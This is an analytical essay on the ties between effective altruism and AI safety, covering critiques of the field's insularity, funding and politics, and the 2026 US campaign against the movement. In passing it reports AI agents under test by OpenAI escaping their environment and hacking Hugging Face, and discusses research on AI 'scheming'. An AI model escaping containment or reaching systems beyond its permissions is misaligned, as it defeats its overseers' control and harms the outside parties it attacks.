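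Self-interest explains most of these positions without reference to effective altruism. OpenAI supported licensing when there was no bill that would have imposed it. Meta, which was giving its models away, had the most to lose from rules that required it to keep control of them. Even Anthropic's support for SB 53 committed it to little that was new, since the law requires large developers to publish a safety plan and Anthropic had been publishing one since 2023.

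## Whether a small community set and judged its own agenda

In 2022, while Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study how people in the field decide what to believe. Ahmed had often met effective altruists at AI events as a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they had seemed a tightly knit group outside the mainstream, and she thought the new money could give them much more influence.

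*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Ahmed and her colleagues, describes the field as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. Their qualitative study traces where the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety came from, then examines four places where the community develops and spreads its ideas.

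The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the community's web forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers that other forum members have posted. She therefore gets her arguments, her career plans and the research she reads from the same circle of people.

The second site was forecasting, where members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster. A forecast such as Karnofsky's 10 per cent chance of powerful AI within 20 years gives donors and students something to plan around. The third was safety research, where Ahmed and her colleagues were interested in how the community turns moral beliefs into technical problems and policy advice.

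Prize competitions, the fourth site, attract people who might otherwise work on something else. For example, the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for arguments about AI risk. FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and Nick Beckstead, who had run the fund, wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that these activities reinforce one another. For example, forecasts make the research seem urgent, and career advisers supply people to do it. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence people who have never visited the forums.

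That is a convincing description, but much of it would fit other fields. Economists also train their own students, review one another's papers and award one another prizes. Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left parallel communities such as AI ethics for others to study, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than those communities. They called their work an initial landscape. The group was also studying how alignment researchers work day to day, according to a talk notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre.

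In her interview with Hendrix, Ahmed said that she and some colleagues had seen forum users suggest playing down a project's connection to effective altruism, whereas researchers in many fields have to disclose who funds them. She gave no examples. She also said that some computer science professors had used Future Fund money to get out of a semester's teaching, and had thought of it as an ordinary grant without asking what the donor wanted to promote.

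### Criticism from inside

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field from within in *Democratising Risk*, released in December 2021. Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded. They agreed that human extinction deserved serious study but objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines longtermism with the hope that technology will transform humanity and allow it to settle space.

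Cremer and Kemp mainly criticized the definition of existential risk as a loss of humanity's potential. If people lived well on Earth for a million years but never left it, someone who shares Bostrom's hopes of settling the galaxy might call that a catastrophe, though most people would probably be happy with it. A researcher who uses the definition therefore takes a side on what the future should be like before measuring any danger. Cremer and Kemp wanted to separate the study of how humanity might go extinct from the ethics of why extinction would matter. They also wanted a more diverse field and more public say in its policy recommendations.

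In a forum post about the paper, Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost friends and collaborators over it. She said some colleagues had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending the field's funders. Outsiders can't check this account against the correspondence, and some reviewers may have just thought the paper was weak. There is no public evidence that a donor tried to suppress it. But researchers can censor themselves without being told to, especially when a couple of donors provide most of the money.

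Cremer and Kemp also complained that a narrow group was making moral judgements on everyone's behalf. In Rethink Priorities' 2020 survey of effective altruists across all causes, 71 per cent of respondents were male, 76 per cent were white and 82 per cent were 34 or younger. Most had a degree or were studying for one. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that the crowd at a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 was mostly men, nearly all of them white.

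Computer science has a similar imbalance, since women earn only about a fifth of its doctorates in North America. A field that recruits programmers would be mostly male even if effective altruism had never existed. The imbalance probably matters little when a team tests whether a model hides its reasoning, but it matters more when the team decides which disasters deserve attention. Philip Thigo's complaints in New Delhi about the usual definition of existential risk showed this.

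### Who checks the research

The debate about insularity has since shifted to how the field checks its results. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a 2025 article in Transformer, describes a research community that trains its own members and publishes much of its work online. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they rarely published in academic venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

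Speed is a better excuse for avoiding academic review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months. Academic review in computer science also has serious problems, including overworked reviewers who hand papers to ChatGPT. Most machine-learning researchers now post their work online before anyone has reviewed it. Critics worry that safety researchers often get their feedback from people who already share their assumptions. To join the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, newcomers have to earn the trust of existing members, and a job in the field isn't enough.

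In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams believed they had taught apes to use sign language. Later analysis suggested that the animals were mostly copying their trainers, who had read too much into a few striking cases. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in scheming research. A small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers, and most of those authors already expected powerful AI soon. Summerfield's team took the danger seriously and wanted better experiments, with proper control conditions.

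Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie classified them all himself. A new paper also can't cite a replication if nobody has had time to attempt one. He didn't report the same figure for ordinary machine-learning papers, which may be no better.

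Some leading insiders share the concern. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts in the field what mistakes their community had made. According to the Transformer article on the protest, their most common complaints were that the community relied too much on theoretical arguments and was too insular.

Insularity may lead researchers to exaggerate AI's dangers, but AI companies distort the record in a different way, through internal reviews that would hide dangers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything that made the company look bad. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its harms.

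The critics have had trouble with peer review too. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday. In *Introduction for the special issue*, the issue's editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. They told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had discouraged several contributors from writing about power. The contributors therefore reviewed one another's papers for the special issue. That may have been the only way to get the work published, but critics of AI safety complain about the same practice.

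### Prizes for disagreement

Defenders of the field can point out that it pays for criticism. Open Philanthropy received 135 entries for its 2023 contest on AI timelines and risk. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to an essay arguing that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected AI to transform the economy soon. A second prize of $37,500 went to an essay that put the chance of deceptive AI arising by default below 1 per cent. Open Philanthropy gave a further $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a tournament in which the best general forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent and specialists put it at 3 per cent.

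The donor would not have rewarded that work if it had only wanted reassurance, but it chose both the questions and the judges. Commenting on the results, Sanders was disappointed that five of the six winning essays were about risk and only one was about whether transformative AI would arrive by 2043. The contest could improve the donor's decisions, but the donor remained free to ignore the winners.

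Publication figures are better evidence that the field has opened up. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, or from about 35 papers to nearly 1,300. Most of this work appeared at conferences that effective altruists don't control, and its authors must include many people with no connection to the movement.

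A reader who disagreed with the Transformer article on insularity made a similar point about MATS, the training programme for new researchers, writing that most of its scholars publish at a major conference. The reader added that the team behind *AI 2027* had worked closely with the researchers who regard AI as a "normal technology". The reader gave no figures. A conference paper doesn't prove that anyone has repeated the experiment, but it does mean that reviewers outside the community could have rejected the work.

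### The TESCREAL paper

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a much broader accusation in the same issue of First Monday. Torres, a philosopher, had spent ten years in the circles they criticise. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the two coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the site. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older movements that hope to remake people with technology, build superhuman intelligence or spread minds through space.

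In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the effort to build AGI descends from the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, and that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes survived. In their view, the resulting AI systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid responsibility. They want engineers to build systems that have defined tasks and can be tested properly.

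Some of the ancestry is easy to establish. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. In 2002 Nick Bostrom included "dysgenic" pressures, the idea that less intelligent people might have more children, in a list of possible existential risks, although he thought genetic change was too slow to matter. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to an extropian mailing list in the 1990s.

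This history doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical method of regression, which epidemiologists still rightly use. If an AI system can copy itself to another computer and resist attempts to shut it down, it is dangerous whatever Huxley believed. The worry also has other sources, such as the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that more capable machines could come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts.

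An idea's origin matters more when the idea is a value judgement, or when people accept it because they trust whoever proposed it. Bostrom's argument for putting existential risk first depends partly on how good he thinks a future full of digital minds would be. A reader who learns that some of his intellectual predecessors ranked people by intelligence has good reason to examine that judgement carefully, though it could still be sound.

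Besides the claim about ancestry, TIME's profile of Gebru reports a claim that these ideologies affect what their followers are willing to tolerate. This second claim is about people alive now, so researchers could test it, perhaps by comparing the decisions of engineers who hold these beliefs with those of engineers who don't. Torres told Hendrix that many employees of the leading AI companies reject the ideologies or don't know about them. If so, ordinary commercial pressure may explain much of the harm done by the companies' products.

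Torres thinks the profit motive is at most half the explanation, and that almost nobody would be discussing AGI without these movements. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI took ideas from the movements, so the claim is plausible as an explanation of how the companies began, but less plausible for the billions that Microsoft and Google have invested since.

Critics of the acronym object that it groups together people who disagree. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing version of transhumanism, compared it to a conspiracy theory in 2023 and complained that it left out their tradition. Effective altruism fits especially poorly, because many of its members give to malaria charities and have no interest in digital minds. Torres also argues that some transhumanists would accept the end of our species if posthuman successors replaced it. Some have written that they would, but a parent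 who fears that AI will kill her children does not share that aim.

Silva and Oduro's study of conference papers builds on the TESCREAL paper. They argue that AI safety has defined harm to Black people as a subject for others to study. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Eleven per cent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

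Part of that gap comes from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. Each paper could have only one main category. Their definition of ethics included discrimination, while their definition of safety centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, so a paper mainly about racism would almost always count as ethics. They also worked only from titles and abstracts. Still, a safety paper could easily mention race in passing, for example when it tests which groups a model will insult, so eight is a strikingly low number. It is evidence of neglect, whether or not the neglect began with eugenics.

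### Hinton, Bengio and the question of independence

The best reply to the charge that a small community invented the danger is that distinguished scientists from outside effective altruism now believe in it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton left Google the same month so that he could speak freely about the risks.

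Hinton and Bengio had known about the argument for years. Hinton discussed it with Bostrom at a meeting in London in 2015, though at the time he didn't expect machines to match people for decades. Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI research that year. Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for safety research in 2017. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, had also received Open Philanthropy money.

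Both men had therefore had some contact with the community before they endorsed its concerns, but their endorsements could still have been independent judgements. Neither man warned publicly about extinction when he first encountered the argument, and both changed their minds after seeing what language models could do. Hinton's reason was also partly his own. He had come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains, because many copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it.

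Money is a poor explanation for Hinton and Bengio's change of view. Hinton gave up a job at Google, and Bengio's warnings came six years after the Montreal grant. Bengio's new safety organisation, LawZero, opened in 2025 with support from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, but by then he had been warning about the danger for two years. The funding can't have caused those warnings, though it could make it harder for him to change his mind again.

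Famous supporters are also a selected group. LeCun, the third winner of the award, rejects the extinction argument, so counting only Hinton and Bengio gives a misleading picture of expert opinion. AI Impacts partly avoided this problem in its 2023 survey by inviting everyone who had published at six major AI conferences or journals. Of the 2,778 respondents, 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

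AI Impacts, which came out of the safety community, wrote the questions, and only about 15 per cent of the people it contacted replied. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Even so, more than a thousand researchers gave that answer, roughly as many people as McAleese counted in the whole AI safety field two years later. A small community did much to put the question on the agenda, but by 2023 it was no longer alone in taking the danger seriously.

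### Whether the two should separate

This wider support is one reason some people want AI safety to separate from effective altruism. A security engineer or a trade unionist may want strict rules for AI without caring whether charity should go to malaria nets or farm animal welfare. A separate field could recruit such people more easily and would suffer less from scandals such as FTX. Effective altruists could go back to comparing causes with less pressure to defend one of them.

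Transformer describes effective altruism and AI safety as distinct but "deeply entangled", because they still share donors, conferences and many of their best-known people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that people worry about what they can already feel, such as losing their jobs, but don't necessarily dismiss the more extreme dangers. A movement that included these people would probably have to let them help choose its priorities. Some safety advocates have resisted this because they fear that concerns about jobs and surveillance would push extinction out of new laws. AI ethics researchers make the reverse argument, that attention to extinction displaces attention to present harms.

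Changing a group's name would be much easier than really separating it from effective altruism, and could give Ahmed more reason to complain about disclosure. If a group stopped mentioning effective altruism but kept the same donors, board members and reviewers, a senator's aide who read its website would learn less about it than before.

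## The political campaign against effective altruism in the United States

In 2023, most of the people who accused effective altruism of holding AI back were investors. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs AI start-ups, wrote in June that concern about "AI risk" had developed into a cult. He divided its supporters into "Baptists", who sincerely feared the technology, and "bootleggers", who hoped regulation would protect their businesses. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in the company, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. In December, *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult* (Bordelon, 2023) reported the cult accusation in Politico.

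The quarrel didn't yet follow party lines, and Khosla raised money for President Biden the next spring. But in July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump that month, citing AI policy as one reason. Dustin Moskovitz was a major Democratic donor, and about 70 per cent of effective altruists in a 2024 survey leaned left, as Forlini notes. After the election Trump made another venture capitalist, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

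### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* attacked Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, for a 2017 speech in which he told effective altruists that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions". An unnamed former defence official called this infiltration. RAND replied that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. He had given the advice openly, but to effective altruists in particular.

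Sacks made a much broader charge that November, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires (Fortune, 2025). He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has catalogued hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin.

The sum is plausible, since Coefficient Giving alone had put roughly $700 million into AI safety by the end of 2025. But much of that money paid for technical research and training courses, which few voters encounter, and extinction was a minor subject in news coverage of AI's harms. Sacks was right that a few donors paid for most of the advocacy groups, but their funding doesn't explain why people who had never heard of those groups disliked AI.

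Sacks had a financial interest too. His venture firm owns stakes in many AI start-ups, and government ethics officials required it to sell only some of its AI holdings, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. That interest is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't refute them.

### Three triggers in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

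On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. The post had 170 million views by the time the pseudonymous conservative researcher DataRepublican described its effect in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. According to DataRepublican, right-wing users of X suspected a campaign and began tracing the funding of groups such as METR, which tests AI models, and they kept finding effective altruists.

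Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Trump disagreed, saying that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". He also called the danger a hoax and claimed that a conspiracy against data centres was helping China, according to Yáñez-Richards's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026).

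### The Pentagon's slogan and the memo

In mid-September the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used its chief technology officer's account to post "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. In another statement, the Pentagon promised that the United States would "NEVER be an effective-altruist country", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of "defective altruism". Before Coxon's resignation, Hegseth had accused Anthropic of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" against the military, in a dispute over the company's refusal to allow some military uses of its models.

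On 24 September, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) revealed a memo that had begun circulating inside the White House that week. Others soon called it the White House memo, but Axios reported that it was written by a Trump political adviser who didn't work there. It is therefore stronger evidence of what Trump's allies wanted him to believe than of official policy.

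In the memo, the adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. A section called "The Anthropic knot" covered Amodei's sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky. The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, without tying them directly to Amodei. In later coverage, Yáñez-Richards attributes the word "globalist" to the memo, but the Axios report attributes it to an unnamed person close to the administration.

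The memo's best-known line accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Each item has some basis. Some effective altruists, for example, fund better treatment of farmed shrimp. But they usually count a foreigner's wellbeing as equal to a citizen's, which is different from putting the foreigner first. A voter can still reasonably object to equal weight, because most people think a government owes more to its own citizens.

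Much of the rest of the campaign came from newspapers and newsletters. In May, the New York Post claimed that the movement had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in newsrooms, in a story reposted as Awesome Capital's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026). Its evidence included a columnist who asked readers for donations in his column, but this doesn't show that he took orders from the movement. In the autumn, The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* criticized the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) for paying recent graduates to recruit students. That complaint is better supported, because students at other universities have also described pressure to recruit.

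### Checking the claim of a coordinated slowdown

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed case for a conspiracy. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. It presented the Hugging Face attack, two bills in Congress, the open letter, an outside investigation of the attack, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay as stages of one operation, and for most of them it listed ties between the people involved and effective altruism.

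| Kind of link | Examples from the Review | Support for coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Tallinn's fund supports Encode AI, which helped with the open letter; Coefficient supports Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack | Weak: donors often support groups that already agree |
| Employment | Page Hedley, who helped with the letter, used to work at Longview Philanthropy; the investigator Ajeya Cotra used to work at Coefficient | Weak: former colleagues can work together, but also separately |
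| Forum accounts | METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has had an EA Forum account since 2014 | None: anyone can open one |
| Acquaintance | Marriages, shared houses and former relationships | Very weak: private contact was possible |
| Direct help and timing | Two nonprofits supported the letter; allies shared Coxon's post within minutes | Some, for each event separately |

Most of these links would exist even if nobody had planned anything, because the AI safety field is small and relies heavily on one donor. Almost any team qualified to investigate the attack would have included people with similar histories. The same method would also implicate the Review, because Peter Thiel, who co-founded the paper, was for years a major donor to MIRI, and Sacks edited the paper as a student.

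The timing of Coxon's announcement is better evidence. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people reposted him within 15 minutes, including Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Coxon must have arranged the interview in advance, and a few allies probably knew what was coming. People who resign in protest often prepare this way. The open letter was organised too, but its organisers named the two nonprofits that helped.

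The Review cites no message, payment or shared plan that connects the letter, the resignation and the essay. It also doesn't show that anyone in the network caused the attack, which OpenAI's own agents carried out. Musk's actions are also hard to reconcile with its theory, because he endorsed Amodei's essay but had helped spread an exposé of effective altruist influence earlier in the year.

Advocates do prepare to use such moments, which is very different from manufacturing a crisis. After the November elections Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, urged people to draft laws before the next "warning shot", when politicians would be more willing to act. He said so in public, and lobbyists for many causes do the same.

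The article also contains errors:

- It describes more than 1,200 agents conspiring to escape. METR's investigation found about 1,200 agents using a shared message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.
- It dates the disclosure to 21 July, but Hugging Face had reported the break-in on 16 July.
- It calls the attack a "standalone" incident. Curi and Caputo refer to several episodes in which AI agents hacked outside companies.
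- It says that Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute. He is one of several co-founders, along with Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, whom Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* also names, and he doesn't run it.
- It says that two congressmen took donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so rankings of this kind normally add up gifts from a company's employees and its political committee.

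More importantly, the Review doesn't mention that Hedley and Steven Adler, who lead Guidelight AI Standards, the other nonprofit behind the letter, both used to work at OpenAI. It mentions Hedley's forum account and Adler's time at an institute that promotes technological progress, but their jobs at OpenAI best explain why AI company employees would trust them.

### Replies from the movement and from Anthropic

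Peter Singer at first took the Pentagon's post for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could oppose effectiveness. He cited GiveWell's estimate that $2.6 billion in donations to its recommended charities would save more than 340,000 lives. He pointed out that Alan Turing had warned about intelligent machines in the 1950s, long before effective altruism existed.

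This is a good answer to the memo's contempt for helping foreigners, but it is less useful against Sacks, who could admire the malaria charities GiveWell recommends and still object to the movement's influence on AI policy.

CEA responded more mildly. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that it should explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity to be more open. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, but conceded to Khaleej Times that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

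Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. Curi and Caputo quote Daniela Amodei, who said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, an early employee, who said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has repeatedly said that he isn't a member of the movement. The memo's author was wrong to treat a marriage as proof of an ideology, but these statements don't address the company's early investors or Karnofsky's job there, which are matters of record.

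An Economist editorial, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, judged the accusations of fanaticism too crude. It credited effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress, but argued that they had probably sped it up by helping to start competing companies. This criticism is more serious than anything quoted from the memo, and the editorial made it while agreeing that effective altruists have a point about the risks.

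### Conservatives who want regulation

Neither party is united on this. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Axios that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit". On the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argued that the philosophy gives very rich people a moral excuse for piling up wealth and power.

Trump's staff disagree about AI. In May 2026 he was about to sign an executive order on powerful models when Sacks talked him out of it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were unhappy, and Trump later signed a shorter version at their urging. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banking system, a concern that doesn't depend on effective altruism.

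Humans First, a conservative group that wants stricter AI rules, grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Incorporation records list the centre's staff as the group's first employees, and the centre lent it start-up money, according to Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), which relied on reporting by Fox News and NBC. The centre has received more than $12 million from Coefficient, according to The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to effective altruism.

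Humans First began as a bipartisan group. The speakers and organisers at a meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026 included Joe Allen, an associate of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later Humans First relaunched as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Its progressive staff left to form their own group. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right worked too differently to share an organisation.

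Sacks called Humans First "a censorship power play". Other critics called it astroturf, meaning a campaign by wealthy interests that poses as a popular movement. Kremer replied that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he hadn't given to the centre for several years, and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. Her reply doesn't resolve the concern about the loan. People with ties to effective altruism did help create the group, and the conservatives it asks for support should know that.

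But Humans First's origin doesn't make its members' views insincere. Kremer says she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking for government tests of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that an employee of the Future of Life Institute also signed openly. By October, the group had its own platform. Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, describes an "America First" programme that many effective altruists would dislike, at least on visas.

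Turnout is a fairer test of popular support, and Fox News found that several of Humans First's July protests against data centres drew few people. That makes the group look weak as an organisation, though polls show that many Republicans share its concerns. Wiblin cites one in which almost 80 per cent of Republicans wanted to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development.

### Campaign money on both sides

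Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million behind it and copied the cryptocurrency industry's approach of spending heavily in both parties. It wants light national rules that would override state laws. Public First wants stricter rules and also supports candidates in both parties. It set up a $15 million project aimed at conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

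| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Primary involving Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published just after the vote. They are surprising because in July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described the safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising. In September, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future.

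Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, since many of its candidates were in safe seats. Bores's race is more informative. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in June, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. One race can't show whether the attacks on him worked, but this one shows that the industry's opponents could afford to compete.

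Both networks were small by the standards of 2026. Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections, mostly for causes unrelated to AI safety.

### What the November elections show

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won House seats with help from Public First. The industry's most embarrassing loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. The Republican senator Darline Graham lost there after committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, supporting her.

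Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, overstated the results when he called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also found that both AI networks had largely stayed out of the general election after fighting in the primaries.

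In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) calculated that crypto and AI committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. This widely shared statistic is weak evidence about AI, because most of the losing money seems to be the $64 million that the crypto industry spent in Ohio against Sherrod Brown.

Polls give a better idea of how voters felt about AI. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. In another, 56 per cent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Because that question combined two subjects, a voter worried about a data centre's water use would count the same as one who feared extinction. In a Politico poll in September, 63 per cent saw at least a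 moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

These results make it unlikely that the attacks on effective altruism had persuaded most Americans to stop worrying about AI. They don't show that voters supported the movement, which many had probably never heard of.

The new Congress will still need Republican votes to pass an AI law that Trump opposes. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so up to 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Republicans Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have already led efforts in the Senate to regulate AI.
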